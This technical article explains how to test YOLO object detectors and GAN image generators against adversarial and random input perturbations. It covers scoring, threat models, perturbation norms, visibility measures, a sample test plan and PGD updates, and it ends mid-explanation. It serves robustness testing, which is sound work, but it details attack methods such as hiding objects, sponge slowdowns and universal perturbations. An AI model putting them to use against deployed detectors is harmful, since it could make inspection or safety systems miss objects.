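# Testing the robustness of YOLO object detectors and GAN image generators to input perturbation

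## Detectors, generators and small changes to their inputs

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class name and a score. YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", is a family of fast detectors that Joseph Redmon and colleagues began in 2015. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, produces an image from random numbers or from another image. Both are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training program fits to examples. In both, a change to the input too small for a person to notice can turn a good output into a bad one.

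The weakness matters because of what these models are used for. *Delving into YOLO Object Detection Models* (Apostolidis and Papakostas, 2025) lists vehicles, robots, surveillance and agriculture among the uses of object detection, along with YOLO models that locate breast lesions and deformed vertebrae. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of YOLO-Based Weed Detection in Precision Agriculture* (2026) adds robotic weeding and precision spraying, where weeds the detector misses go unsprayed. Ultralytics (2026), the company that maintains the best-known branch of YOLO, markets its models for factories and shops.

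### One image through a YOLO detector

A camera above a conveyor belt might deliver frames of 1280 by 720 pixels. By default, the Ultralytics software "letterboxes" each frame: it scales the frame so that the longer side is 640 pixels, then pads the shorter side to make a square. It also divides the pixel values by 255 to convert them from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1. The network's input is therefore a block of 640 × 640 × 3 = 1,228,800 numbers between 0 and 1.

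Resizing an image changes the input and can lower a detector's score by itself. When Apostolidis and Papakostas resized 5,000 test photographs to 640 by 640 before attacking them, the detectors' scores fell, and the researchers had to use the lower scores as their clean baseline. Any test should record whether the perturbation is added before or after resizing, because shrinking an image blends neighbouring pixels and can remove part of a perturbation added earlier.

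Next, the backbone, a stack of layers, slides small filters over the image to turn pixels into maps of features such as edges, textures and parts. A second group of layers, the neck, merges coarse maps with fine ones. Finally, the head lays three grids over the image, of 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells, and makes one prediction per cell, which gives 8,400 candidate boxes. In *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), each candidate consists of four box coordinates and one score per class, or 84 numbers for COCO, the standard collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes. The detector does all of this in a single pass, whereas older two-stage detectors first propose regions and then classify them.

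Nearly all of the 8,400 candidates are useless, so the software discards those whose best score falls below a confidence cut-off, 0.25 by default. Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same object, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box of that class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, then repeats with the next highest-scoring box that remains.

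Some recent versions can skip this last step. YOLOv10, which a Tsinghua University group released in May 2024, introduced NMS-free training to the YOLO family, according to Ultralytics' *YOLOv10 vs YOLO26*. YOLO26 has two heads on one backbone. The "one-to-many" head produces the 8,400 candidates and needs NMS, while the "one-to-one" head is trained to give a single box per object and returns at most 300. Jocher and colleagues described the one-to-one head as the default in June 2026, but the current Ultralytics documentation says that NMS is now the default and that a user must set `nms=False` to drop it. Without NMS, accuracy is 0.6 to 0.8 points lower, depending on model size.

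This matters for testing because one file of weights now holds two detectors. Some attacks target NMS by shrinking boxes until they no longer overlap, so that NMS keeps them all. The one-to-one head has no suppression step to exploit, though it may well fail in other ways. Jocher and colleagues also note that some hardware formats cannot run the one-to-one decoding, so export to those formats falls back to the other head. The deployed detector can therefore differ from the tested one without anyone having chosen it.

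As of December 2026, the newest Ultralytics version is YOLO26, released in January. The Ultralytics model list describes YOLO27 as in final development, with no launch date and no weights to download. No single organization controls the version numbering. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026) recounts that the line split into branches after YOLOv3, with YOLOv6 coming from the Chinese company Meituan and YOLOv5, YOLOv8, YOLO11 and YOLO26 from Ultralytics. *YOLOv14* (Lu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), published in August by a group at Nanjing University of Posts and Telecommunications, describes a model built on YOLOv12 rather than YOLO26. A higher number does not necessarily mean a later model of the same design, and a robustness result applies only to the exact weights tested.

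### Scoring the boxes

To tell whether a perturbation did damage, a tester needs the detector's score on unperturbed inputs. That score is based on intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a bolt fills a 100 by 100 pixel box and the detector places a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right, the two boxes share 9,000 square pixels and together cover 11,000, so the IoU is 0.82.

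Suppose the image contains two such bolts and the detector returns three boxes. Box A is the one just described. Box B is a duplicate 60 pixels to the right of the same bolt, and it overlaps A too little for NMS to remove it. Box C is 23 pixels off the second bolt. A common rule counts a box as correct if it has an IoU of at least 0.5 with a true box that hasn't already been matched to a higher-scoring box.

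| Box | Score | IoU with its bolt | Correct at 0.5? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.82 | yes | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.25 | no | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.63 | yes | 2/3 | 2/2 |

Precision is the share of returned boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector found. Going down the list from the highest score traces a curve of one against the other. Average precision (AP) is the area under that curve, which Apostolidis and Papakostas write as a sum over the steps of the list:

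AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) · Pₙ

Here Pₙ and Rₙ are precision and recall after the n-th box. In the example, AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.83. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes.

AP depends heavily on the IoU threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, box C no longer counts and AP drops to 0.5; at 0.85, box A fails as well and AP is zero. The usual COCO score, mAP50-95, averages over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. For these three boxes it is 0.45. YOLO26 models with NMS score between 40.9 and 57.5 on this measure, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

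A perturbation can make a detector miss objects in use without changing its mAP. The score depends on the order of the boxes, and evaluation software normally sets the confidence cut-off close to zero so that it can draw the whole curve. If a perturbation lowers the confidence of box C from 0.60 to 0.20, C is still third in the list and AP is still 0.83. On the production line, where the cut-off is 0.25, the detector no longer reports the second bolt.

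### Two kinds of GAN

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs in 2014 as a contest between two networks. The generator G turns a vector of random numbers z into an image. The discriminator D receives an image, real or generated, and outputs its estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the image is real. Training seeks

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where x is a real image from the training set and E stands for the average. The first term is highest when D gives real images a value near 1, and the second when it gives generated ones a value near 0. The training program alternates between adjusting D to raise the sum and adjusting G to lower it. If G ever matched the distribution of real images exactly, the best D could do would be to answer 1/2 every time, and the sum would settle at −log 4. In practice G usually maximises log D(G(z)) instead, because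 an early discriminator rejects fakes so confidently that the original term gives G almost nothing to learn from. When training ends, engineers normally throw the discriminator away and keep the generator.

The word "adversarial" in the name refers only to this contest. It does not mean that anyone trained the generator to withstand an attack.

The form of an input perturbation depends on the generator's input. StyleGAN, which Nvidia researchers published in 2018, takes a latent code of 512 random numbers. A small network first converts the code into settings for each layer, which control features from pose down to hair texture. A perturbation is a small change to this code. Because there are no input pixels, an intensity such as 8/255 has no meaning, and the change is naturally measured against the typical length of the code, about 22.6 (the square root of 512). In most products the software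 generates the code at random, so an outsider can change it only if the service accepts codes from users. The more common concern is stability, meaning whether a small change to the code produces a slightly different picture or a broken one.

Pix2pix (2016) and CycleGAN (2017) turn one image into another. Pix2pix learns from matched pairs, such as a street plan and an aerial photograph of the same place. CycleGAN learns without pairs by training one generator to turn horses into zebras, for example, and another to do the reverse, while penalising differences between the original image and the result of passing it through both. Perturbing the input means changing its pixels, as it does for a detector. However, the standard code for both models rescales pixels to run from −1 to 1, twice the width of the detector's 0-to-1 range, so a change of 8/255 for the detector is equivalent to 16/255 for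 the generator, and using 8/255 for both would halve the strength of the attack on the generator.

Engineers use StyleGAN-type generators to make synthetic faces and extra pictures of rare product defects. They use image-to-image generators to make simulator frames look like photographs, turn daytime driving scenes into night ones, and convert one type of medical scan into another. Some of these pictures become training data for detectors, so a generator's faults can end up in a YOLO model.

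### The adversarial example as an optimisation problem

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that they could make an image classifier fail by adding a perturbation that people could not see, and that the same altered image often fooled a separately trained network. A year later, Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy gave a simple explanation and a fast one-step attack, FGSM. If a model's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, an attacker can raise the score by moving every input by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. No single change is visible, but the total across 1,228,800 inputs can be large. Real networks are not weighted sums, but they behave enough like them over short distances for the attack to work.

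The definition in use today puts this in terms of the loss, the number that measures how wrong a model's output is. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights θ to make the loss small. The attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, write the attacker's problem as

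max over δ of L(x + δ, θ, y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where x is the clean image, y the correct answer, δ the perturbation and ε the attack intensity. The adversarial example is x + δ. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer adds a second goal to the same formula, to make the loss for that answer small.

A classifier's loss measures one kind of error, but Winter and colleagues explain that a detector's loss typically adds up three, which are errors in the class, in the position of the box and in the judgement that an object is present. An attacker can target any of these, so a detector can misname an object, misplace it, miss it or invent one. YOLO26 outputs only coordinates and class scores, with no separate score for whether an object is present, so erasing an object means pushing all of its class scores below the cut-off. An image-to-image GAN often has no correct answer y to compare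 its output with. The usual substitute for the loss is the distance between the outputs before and after the perturbation, ‖G(x + δ) − G(x)‖, or the distance from the perturbed output to an image the attacker wants.

The changes a test allows depend on the norm used to limit the size of δ. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, changing every value in a 640 by 640 colour image by 8/255 gives an L∞ of 0.031 and an L2 of about 34.8, and a person would see faint grain at most. Turning a single black pixel white gives an L∞ of 1, the maximum possible, but an L2 of only 1.7. An L∞ limit can therefore allow a faint change everywhere while ruling out one bright dot, and an L2 limit can do the opposite. A value such as ε = 0.03 is hard to interpret without its norm and pixel scale.

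### What the attacker knows, and when there is no attacker

Solving the maximisation directly requires the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel, and computing the gradient requires the model's weights. An attack that uses the weights is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send images to the model and observe its outputs, or compute the perturbation on a different model, the surrogate, and hope that it also works on the target. Using a surrogate is called a transfer attack, and some methods use several surrogates to improve the odds. Winter and colleagues also define a grey-box case, in which the attacker has partial knowledge, perhaps the architecture but not the weights. This case matters for YOLO because many companies start from a public weights file and train it further on their own images, so anyone who downloads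 the same file has a model closely related to the company's.

A corruption is a change to the input that no attacker designed. Apostolidis and Papakostas tested six kinds: fog, pixelation, two types of random noise, defocus blur and motion blur. A corruption can look far worse than an adversarial example yet do less harm. In the weighted-sum model, if the weights are equal in size and every input changes by ε in a random direction, most of the changes cancel. The typical change in the score then grows with the square root of the number of inputs, whereas the change an attacker can cause grows in proportion to the number of inputs. With 1,228,800 inputs, the attacker's change is about 1,100 times larger. The ratio will be different for a real YOLO model, but a detector's robustness to random noise of size 8/255 is not evidence that it would withstand an attack of the same size.

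Corruptions can also be severe, because fog or a bad lens can change pixel values by more than 8/255. When Lu and colleagues distorted COCO photographs as a fisheye lens would, the small YOLOv12 model's score fell from 47.6 to 41.2 mAP. When they gave the photographs the colours and contrast of a video game, it fell to 24.1.

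## Choosing the attacker, the failure and the attack intensity

Before running an attack, a tester should write down which failure the test looks for, who could cause it and how large a change that person may make to the image. A tester who chooses the failure or the size of the change after seeing the results can nearly always find a failure that the model avoided or a change too small to affect it much.

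An input perturbation changes the input to a model that has already been trained. Tampering with the training data is a different attack and needs different tests. *Disrupting Image Translation Based DeepFake Algorithms with Adversarial Attacks* (Yeh, 2020) makes this distinction for generators. Earlier work had corrupted the training of image-to-image models, whereas Yeh used PGD, which takes many small steps along the gradient of the loss, to attack trained pix2pix and CycleGAN models.

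### How a detector can fail

Winter and colleagues classify attacks on detectors by their effect on the detector's bounding boxes. In a vanishing attack, the detector stops reporting an object, so a cracked bolt passes inspection. In a fabrication attack, it reports objects that do not exist, so the line rejects good parts or stops. A mislabelling attack leaves the box in place and changes the class. Some attacks, such as Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion (OSFD), aim only to make the output wrong and produce a mixture of these errors.

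An attack can also misplace boxes. ShiftAttack raises the confidence of a badly placed prediction until it outscores the better ones for the same object, so NMS keeps the bad box and deletes the rest. The object is still detected and given the right class, but a robot arm that used the box to aim its grip would miss.

The last failure on the list is slowness. Phantom Sponges, an attack that works only on YOLO models, adds one fixed pattern to every image. The pattern creates many false boxes while leaving most real detections alone, and NMS takes longer because it has more boxes to compare. NMS compares up to 190 pairs when 20 boxes pass the confidence cut-off, and would compare up to about 35 million if all 8,400 candidates passed. On a production line where the software has a few dozen milliseconds to reject a part, a correct answer that comes late is as bad as a wrong one. The attack should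 have little effect on YOLO26's one-to-one head, which skips NMS.

A name such as "vanishing" is too loose to score. Winter and colleagues give two examples of how published definitions differ. Ensemble-based Black-box Attacks on Dense Prediction (EBAD), a mislabelling attack, counts an image as fooled when the detector gives the victim object the chosen wrong label in a box with an IoU above 0.3. Adversarial Semantic Contours, a vanishing attack that alters only pixels around an object's outline, treats a detection as correct if its IoU is above 0.5 and its confidence exceeds a cut-off that varies with the detector. A box with an IoU of 0.4 and the chosen wrong label is therefore a mislabelling under EBAD's rule, but a missed object plus a false detection under a 0.5 threshold. The written plan should give the IoU threshold and confidence cut-off next to the name of the failure, and say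 whether any wrong class counts or only a particular one. For a weed sprayer, mistaking one weed for another may not matter, but mistaking a crop for a weed does.

### How a generator can fail

An image-to-image generator can fail by producing an obviously ruined picture. In *Disrupting Deepfakes*, Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff (2020) mainly aimed to cause this failure, to protect people's photographs from software that alters faces. They called an attack successful if a viewer would notice that something was wrong with the output. To measure this, they compared the generator's outputs for the clean and perturbed photographs and counted an image as disrupted when the L2 error between them reached 0.05, a level at which the damage was very noticeable in their examples.

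An attack can also make a generator return its input unchanged. Ruiz and colleagues tested this failure separately by computing perturbations against a face-editing network. Without an attack, the average L2 error between input and output was 0.0215. Their best perturbation reduced it to below 0.0001, so the network returned the photograph almost unchanged.

These two tests need different scores. If the attacked network returns the photograph untouched, its output differs from the normal edited output by about 0.0215 on average. This is well under the 0.05 mark, so an attack that completely prevented the edit would usually count as a failure on the scale for ruined pictures. The scale can also count an attack as a success when the face edit went through as requested, because a change in the background can produce a large pixel difference. *LEAT* (2023), a later paper on disrupting face-editing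 software, reports that pixel differences alone are not enough to judge whether a disruption worked, and proposes a broader evaluation.

For industrial use, the worst failure is probably a wrong output that looks correct. Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Image Destruction* that an attack on an image-to-image model can change the words on a sign or the colour of a traffic light, which would mislead people as well as computers. They also note that the output of such models often goes to another model, so a fault in a generated image causes an error in the classifier that receives it. An engineer checking generated training images will discard a ruined one, but is likely to miss that one parked car has disappeared from a night-time street scene. A detector trained on that image may learn to treat a car as background.

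### Who could change the picture

Suppose the model under test inspects parts on a production line. An attacker can alter its input only by gaining access to the parts, the camera lens, the connection between the camera and the computer, or the computer.

A security study of a real inspection camera gives some idea of who that might be. In 2025 the industrial-security company Nozomi Networks examined the Cognex IS2000M-120, a "smart camera" that takes and analyses pictures in a single housing, and found nine vulnerabilities. They open three ways in:

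- Someone on the same network segment can record an administrator's login and replay it. The software encrypts the password with the same key every time, so the recording remains valid.
- An operator with a restricted account can create an administrator account and take full control.
- A user of the engineering workstation, with no access to the camera, can edit the backup files stored there. The backups contain the camera's inspection jobs, and the camera runs the altered job once an administrator restores it.

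CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists the cameras as deployed worldwide in critical manufacturing. SecurityWeek reported that they will not receive a patch. Cognex describes them as legacy equipment and recommends newer models.

Nozomi Networks did not report anyone altering images, and an intruder who has taken over such a camera would have little reason to, because it is easier to change the job so that every part passes. The camera also analyses its pictures internally, so someone listening on the network never sees a frame before it is analysed. Many YOLO installations instead use an ordinary network camera that streams to a separate computer. If the stream is unencrypted, someone on that network could alter frames in transit, which makes an attack on pixels realistic to test.

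How well an attack works depends on where the perturbation enters the pipeline. Winter and colleagues ran the AFOG attack on DETR, a transformer-based detector. The detector's mAP fell to 13.2 at the image size the attack used internally, but recovered to 66.6 when they scaled the attacked images back to their original size, compared with 80.3 on clean images. Someone who alters a 1280 by 720 frame before the software shrinks it faces the same difficulty. A test that adds the perturbation after resizing will therefore overstate what this attacker can do, unless the attack accounts for the resizing.

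Speed also limits the choice of attack, because most published attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. In the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, this took EBAD 17 seconds per image, OSFD 44 seconds and the Context-Aware Transfer Attack (CAA) 84 seconds. A camera delivering 30 frames per second allows 33 milliseconds per frame, so at those speeds an attacker could perturb stored images but not live video. For live video, an attacker could compute a universal perturbation beforehand and apply the same pattern to every frame, though universal perturbations are generally weaker. A one-step attack such as FGSM needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network and might keep up with the camera on a fast graphics card.

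### How much the attacker knows

Apostolidis and Papakostas chose black-box attacks for their YOLO tests because, they argue, people attacking a commercial product usually cannot see its weights. That is true of many products, but the models they tested were the official pre-trained ones, which anybody can download. If a company installs one of these files unchanged, any outsider could mount a white-box attack, so the white-box result is the relevant one. Apostolidis and Papakostas also say that white-box tests would give a fuller assessment.

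The case is less clear for a company that further trains a public model file on its own pictures. Winter and colleagues found that small differences between models can weaken an attack. They tested TOG, a set of attacks from 2020, on two implementations of YOLOv3. The strongest version cut mAP from 78.7 to 1.9 on the implementation used to compute the perturbations, but only from 75.8 to 59.5 on the other.

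This is not reliable protection. TOG was designed mainly for white-box success, and newer attacks such as OSFD transfer between models far better. A private model trained from public weights may also be more similar to its parent than two separate YOLOv3 implementations are to each other. And an intruder may be able to copy the private weights, which are usually stored on the computer beside the production line. A sensible plan for a privately trained model is to run both a white-box attack on the deployed weights, which measures the damage if they leak, and a transfer attack computed on the public parent, which measures the damage if they do not.

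"Grey-box" is too vague for a test plan because it covers attackers with very different access to the model. Winter and colleagues use it both for an attacker who knows only the architecture and for EBAD, an attack that needs the victim model's loss value for each query. Ruiz and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows the whole model, including its weights, but not whether the operator blurs images first. It is safer to specify the attacker's access to the architecture, weights, training data and preprocessing, and what the model returns when queried.

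For generators, another choice is whether the attacker knows the editing instruction. Many face editors take an instruction along with the photograph, such as "smile" or "close the eyes". A person who perturbs a photograph to protect it does not know which instruction someone else will later give, and Ruiz and colleagues found that a perturbation computed for the wrong instruction worked less often. A test that gives the attacker the correct instruction makes the attack easier than it would be in practice.

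### The case for and against small perturbations

Most of these tests limit the perturbation to a small change in each pixel. Critics object that real attackers don't need to be subtle. An attacker who can rewrite the pixels in a factory's video stream could replace the frame with yesterday's picture of a good bolt. Someone standing beside the line could cover the lens or attach a printed patch, a kind of attack that Winter and colleagues call "perceptible by design". A small-norm attack requires access to the pixels, a good deal of computation and usually some knowledge of the model. The change is invisible, but that helps the attacker little if nobody is watching the pictures.

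In some settings, it is important that the perturbation is invisible. Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, give the example of a surveillance camera, where a visibly corrupted picture could alert the person at the monitor. A visible perturbation could also be noticed at a factory that stores its images and reviews them after a complaint. The clearest case is face editing, where the "attacker" is the person in the photograph, who wants to post a picture that looks normal to friends but is useless to someone making a fake. However, Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues say in a later paper that earlier invisible disruptions have limitations that may make them impractical in the real world.

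Defenders of small-norm tests mostly use the attack as a worst-case probe, not as a prediction of what a saboteur will do. If a detector gave the right answer for every possible change of up to 8/255 per pixel value, it would also give the right answer for any sensor noise or compression error within that limit. A small limit also keeps the correct answer fixed. After a change of 8/255, a cracked bolt is still visibly cracked, so a detector that misses it has made a mistake. A larger change might hide the crack, and then it is unclear what the detector should report. Finally, another laboratory can repeat the test exactly. Winter and colleagues left physical attacks out of their benchmark because printing, lighting and camera angle vary too much to standardise.

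The defenders have the better argument, but only about measurement. The worst case here means the worst within the chosen limit, and fog alone can change an image by more than that limit allows. An attack also finds only the worst perturbation its search came across, so surviving it is weaker evidence than "worst-case" implies. A small-norm test belongs in the plan because it measures how sensitive a model is to small changes in normal images. It should not be the only test, and a tester should describe it as a simulated attack only if someone could plausibly carry it out.

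### Putting intensities on one scale

Published tests use several units for ε. Multiplying ε by 255 and dividing by the width of the pixel scale converts them all to levels out of 255. The width is 1 for pixel values from 0 to 1 and 2 for values from −1 to 1. On the 0-to-1 scale, the common values 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1 are 2.55, 7.65, 12.75 and 25.5 out of 255, and 8/255 is about 0.031. On the −1-to-1 scale, an ε of 0.05 is only about 6.4 out of 255.

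On a 0–255 pixel scale, ε = 0.01 allows a change of 2.55, but ordinary image files and most camera feeds store pixel values as whole numbers. An attacker whose input must pass through one of them can therefore change a value by at most 2. If the software rounds a change of 2.55 to 3, the attack exceeds the limit. Choosing ε as a whole number divided by 255 avoids the problem.

Some papers do not state the pixel scale, so the reader has to infer it. Apostolidis and Papakostas list their attack settings without a scale, but their values make sense only for pixels from 0 to 1. On a 0-to-255 scale, even their highest intensity, 0.1, would be a tenth of one step and would disappear when the image was saved.

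Ruiz and colleagues do not state their scale either, but their results suggest that pixel values run from −1 to 1. For StarGAN, a face-editing network, they report an average L1 error (the absolute difference per pixel value) of 1.134 and an L2 error of 1.525. Neither average could exceed 1 if pixels ran from 0 to 1, because no two values could differ by more than 1. The standard CycleGAN code, which the researchers used for part of the study, also uses the range −1 to 1. Their ε of 0.05 is therefore very probably 6.4/255, half of what Apostolidis and Papakostas meant by the same number.

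| Test | Models attacked | Intensity as printed | Pixel scale | Out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apostolidis and Papakostas | YOLOv3 to YOLO11 | L∞: 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.07, 0.1 | 0 to 1 (inferred) | 2.55, 7.65, 12.75, 17.85, 25.5 |
| Winter and colleagues, EBAD | YOLOv3 and six other detectors | L∞: 10, 30, 50 | 0 to 255 | 10, 30, 50 |
| Winter and colleagues, CAA | the same | L∞ limit per step: 10, 30 | 0 to 255 | 43.5, 56.1 (measured averages) |
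| Winter and colleagues, OSFD | the same | L∞: 5 | 0 to 255 | 7 (measured) |
| Pham and colleagues | YOLOv8 and others | correlation between images, no L∞ limit | – | – |
| Ruiz and colleagues | StarGAN, GANimation, pix2pixHD, CycleGAN | L∞: 0.05; also 0.1 for GANimation | −1 to 1 (inferred) | 6.4; 12.75 |
| Choi and colleagues | CycleGAN and ten other image-to-image models | L∞: 8; 16 for universal attacks | 0 to 255 | 8; 16 |

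The CAA and OSFD rows show a second difficulty, which is that the largest change to an image can exceed ε. In EBAD, ε is a strict limit on the finished perturbation. In CAA, it limits each step of the attack, and the steps add up, so an ε of 10 produced images in which the largest change averaged 43.5. OSFD with ε set to 5 gave a largest change of 7. A tester can avoid these difficulties by subtracting the original image from the attacked one and recording the largest difference, instead of relying on ε.

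Pham and colleagues define distortion as one minus the normalised cross-correlation, which measures how closely the pattern of light and dark in one image follows that in the other. They set no limit on individual pixels, and their attack runs until it reaches either a chosen distortion or a chosen success rate. With the second option, the tester fixes the damage and finds how small a perturbation will cause it, which reverses the usual test. The measure misses uniform changes in brightness because the formula subtracts each image's average brightness. For example, adding 20 to every pixel value gives a distortion of zero as long as no value goes over 255.

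### How visible a perturbation is

Two perturbations with the same ε can look very different, because one attack may change every pixel by the full ε while another changes only a few. Choi and colleagues found that the damage to the input varied considerably between models even at the same ε, so they measured it separately with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which depends on the average squared change. If an attack changes every value by 8 out of 255, the ratio is 30.1 decibels. If it changes only a quarter of the values, also by 8, the ratio is 36.1 decibels and the picture looks cleaner.

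Winter and colleagues prefer LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). It measures the distance between the internal values that an image classifier, in this case AlexNet, produces for the original and the attacked image. Earlier research found that this distance matches people's judgements of similarity better than traditional measures do. The following averages are from Winter and colleagues' benchmark, with pixel values from 0 to 255.

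| Attack and setting | Largest change (L∞) | L2 | LPIPS, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, ε = 10 | 10 | 4,224 | 0.11 ± 0.07 |
| CAA, ε = 10 | 43.5 | 4,797 | 0.13 ± 0.08 |
| OSFD, computed on YOLOv3 | 7 | 8,256 | 0.20 ± 0.08 |
| Phantom Sponges | 90.0 | 9,746 | 0.23 ± 0.10 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 56.1 | 9,464 | 0.31 ± 0.13 |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | 30 | 12,339 | 0.40 ± 0.14 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 50 | 20,282 | 0.62 ± 0.16 |

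Their most striking example is OSFD. It has the smallest L∞ of all the attacks, 7, but its LPIPS (0.19 in their discussion, 0.20 in the detailed results) is nearly double that of EBAD at ε = 10. OSFD would be the least visible attack if judged by L∞, but they report that it is plainly not the least visible to the eye.

This comparison is complicated by OSFD's resizing of images during the attack. Winter and colleagues measured its L∞ at the attack's image size, but its L2 and LPIPS after scaling the images back. The VOC2007 test photographs are at most 500 pixels on a side, so each has at most 750,000 values across its three colour channels. Changing every value by 7 would give an L2 of at most about 6,060, but the measured average is 8,256. The rescaled images must therefore differ from the originals by more than an L∞ of 7 allows, and some of the LPIPS score probably comes from the resizing.

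The general point also holds without OSFD. CAA at ε = 10 has a larger L∞ than EBAD at ε = 30 (43.5 against 30) but only a third of the LPIPS. Its largest changes are bigger, but it makes fewer large changes, as the L2 column shows. Winter and colleagues conclude that L2 tracks visibility better than L∞ and might be the better limit for an attack. In their figures, the attacks fall in the same order by L2 as by LPIPS, except for one pair, Phantom Sponges and CAA at ε = 30.

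As a rough guide, Winter and colleagues found that attacks with an average LPIPS below 0.2 were hardly perceptible, while those above 0.3 were visible. They caution that the score varies so much between images that visibility should be judged image by image. CAA at ε = 30 averages 0.31, which is in the visible range, but an image one standard deviation below the average scores 0.18. The same perturbation tends to be visible on a smooth metal surface and hidden in gravel. For a factory whose images all have plain backgrounds, thresholds based on holiday snaps and street scenes may be too high. The tester should look at a sample of attacked images from the actual production line and report their average LPIPS and the share that exceeds 0.3.

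### A filled-in plan

The plan below covers two invented cases: a detector that looks for cracked bolts, and a generator that turns daytime street photographs into night scenes for training data. The intensities are whole steps out of 255 and include 8 so that the results can be compared with published ones. If no one could realistically alter the pixels, that should be recorded in the "attacker" row, and the test then measures only the worst case.

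| Item | Bolt detector | Day-to-night generator |
|---|---|---|
| Model | exact weights file, exported format, head with NMS | exact weights file and preprocessing code |
| Failure | no "crack" box with IoU of at least 0.5 and confidence of at least 0.25 | a vehicle in the day picture is missing from a believable night picture |
| Attacker | someone on the camera network who can alter frames | an outside supplier of street photographs |
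| Knowledge | run 1: everything; run 2: only the public parent file | everything, since the weights are public |
| Entry point | 1280 × 720 frame, before resizing | image file, before resizing |
| Perturbation | one universal pattern; also a new one per frame as a worst case | a new one per image |
| Intensity (L∞) | 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255 | the same, entered as 0.016, 0.031, 0.063 and 0.125 on the −1-to-1 scale |
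| Visibility | LPIPS (AlexNet) for each image, and the share above 0.3 | the same, measured on the input photograph |

If the tester changes a row because of the results, the changed plan is a new test and should be run on images that were not used to decide on the change.

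## Running gradient attacks on a YOLO detector

A tester who has a detector's weights will normally start with a gradient attack. For each image, the attack software works through these steps:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the raw candidate boxes, before the confidence cut-off and NMS remove any.
2. Compute a loss from those candidates. The choice of loss determines which failure the attack aims for.
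3. Use backpropagation, the method by which training software finds out how each weight affects the loss, to find out how each pixel value affects it.
4. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step in the direction that helps the attack.
5. Project the result back into the allowed range, so that no value is more than ε from its original or outside the range of valid pixels.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 a set number of times. Then save the image, run it through the complete deployed pipeline and check for the failure named in the plan.

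The attack uses the raw candidates because their scores change smoothly with the pixel values, so they show whether to raise or lower each pixel's value. The cut-off and NMS either keep a box or delete it, and a tiny change to one pixel rarely changes those decisions, so the final list of boxes doesn't provide this information.

### One update on four pixel values

FGSM takes a single step of the full size ε:

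x′ = clip(x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, "sign" reduces each entry of the gradient to +1 or −1, and "clip" cuts off anything outside the valid pixel range. PGD takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient before each one:

δₜ₊₁ = Π(δₜ + α · sign(∇L(x + δₜ, y)))

The symbol Π stands for the projection in step 5. Cai, Tan and Asif (2023) use this update for detectors in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*. To get a particular wrong answer, the attacker replaces y with that answer and the plus sign with a minus, so that each step lowers the loss for that answer.

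The table follows four pixel values through the fifth update of a PGD attack meant to raise the loss. The numbers are levels out of 255, with ε = 8 and α = 2.

| Pixel value | Original | δ after four steps | Gradient now | δ after the step | δ after projection | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | +4 | +0.0007 | +6 | +6 | 126 |
| B | 61 | −8 | −0.0200 | −10 | −8 | 53 |
| C | 250 | +4 | +0.0001 | +6 | +5 | 255 |
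| D | 33 | +8 | −0.0030 | +6 | +6 | 39 |

The gradient at B is almost 30 times as large as at A, but both take a step of 2 because the L∞ limit applies to each pixel value separately, and the attack gains by changing each one as much as the limit allows. B is already at its limit, so it stays there. C stops at 255, the brightest value an image file can hold. D increased in each of the previous four steps, but the rest of the image has changed since then and the gradient at D now points down. FGSM computes the gradient only once, so it would have left D at +8.

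*TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used ten steps with ε = 0.031 and α = 0.008 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 8 and 2 levels out of 255. Ten steps of 2 add up to 20, so a pixel value can reach its limit of about 8 and still change direction in later steps.

### Why a detector needs a different loss

A classifier produces one set of class scores per image, and an attack succeeds once the correct class no longer has the highest score. A detector usually has several candidates for the same object. Suppose three overlapping candidates cover a crack in a bolt, with scores of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.70. NMS keeps the first and deletes the other two. If an attack lowers only the first score, to 0.10, NMS keeps the second candidate instead, and the detector still reports the crack with a score of 0.85. To hide the crack, the attack has to lower all three scores, along with those of any other candidates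 that could take their place.

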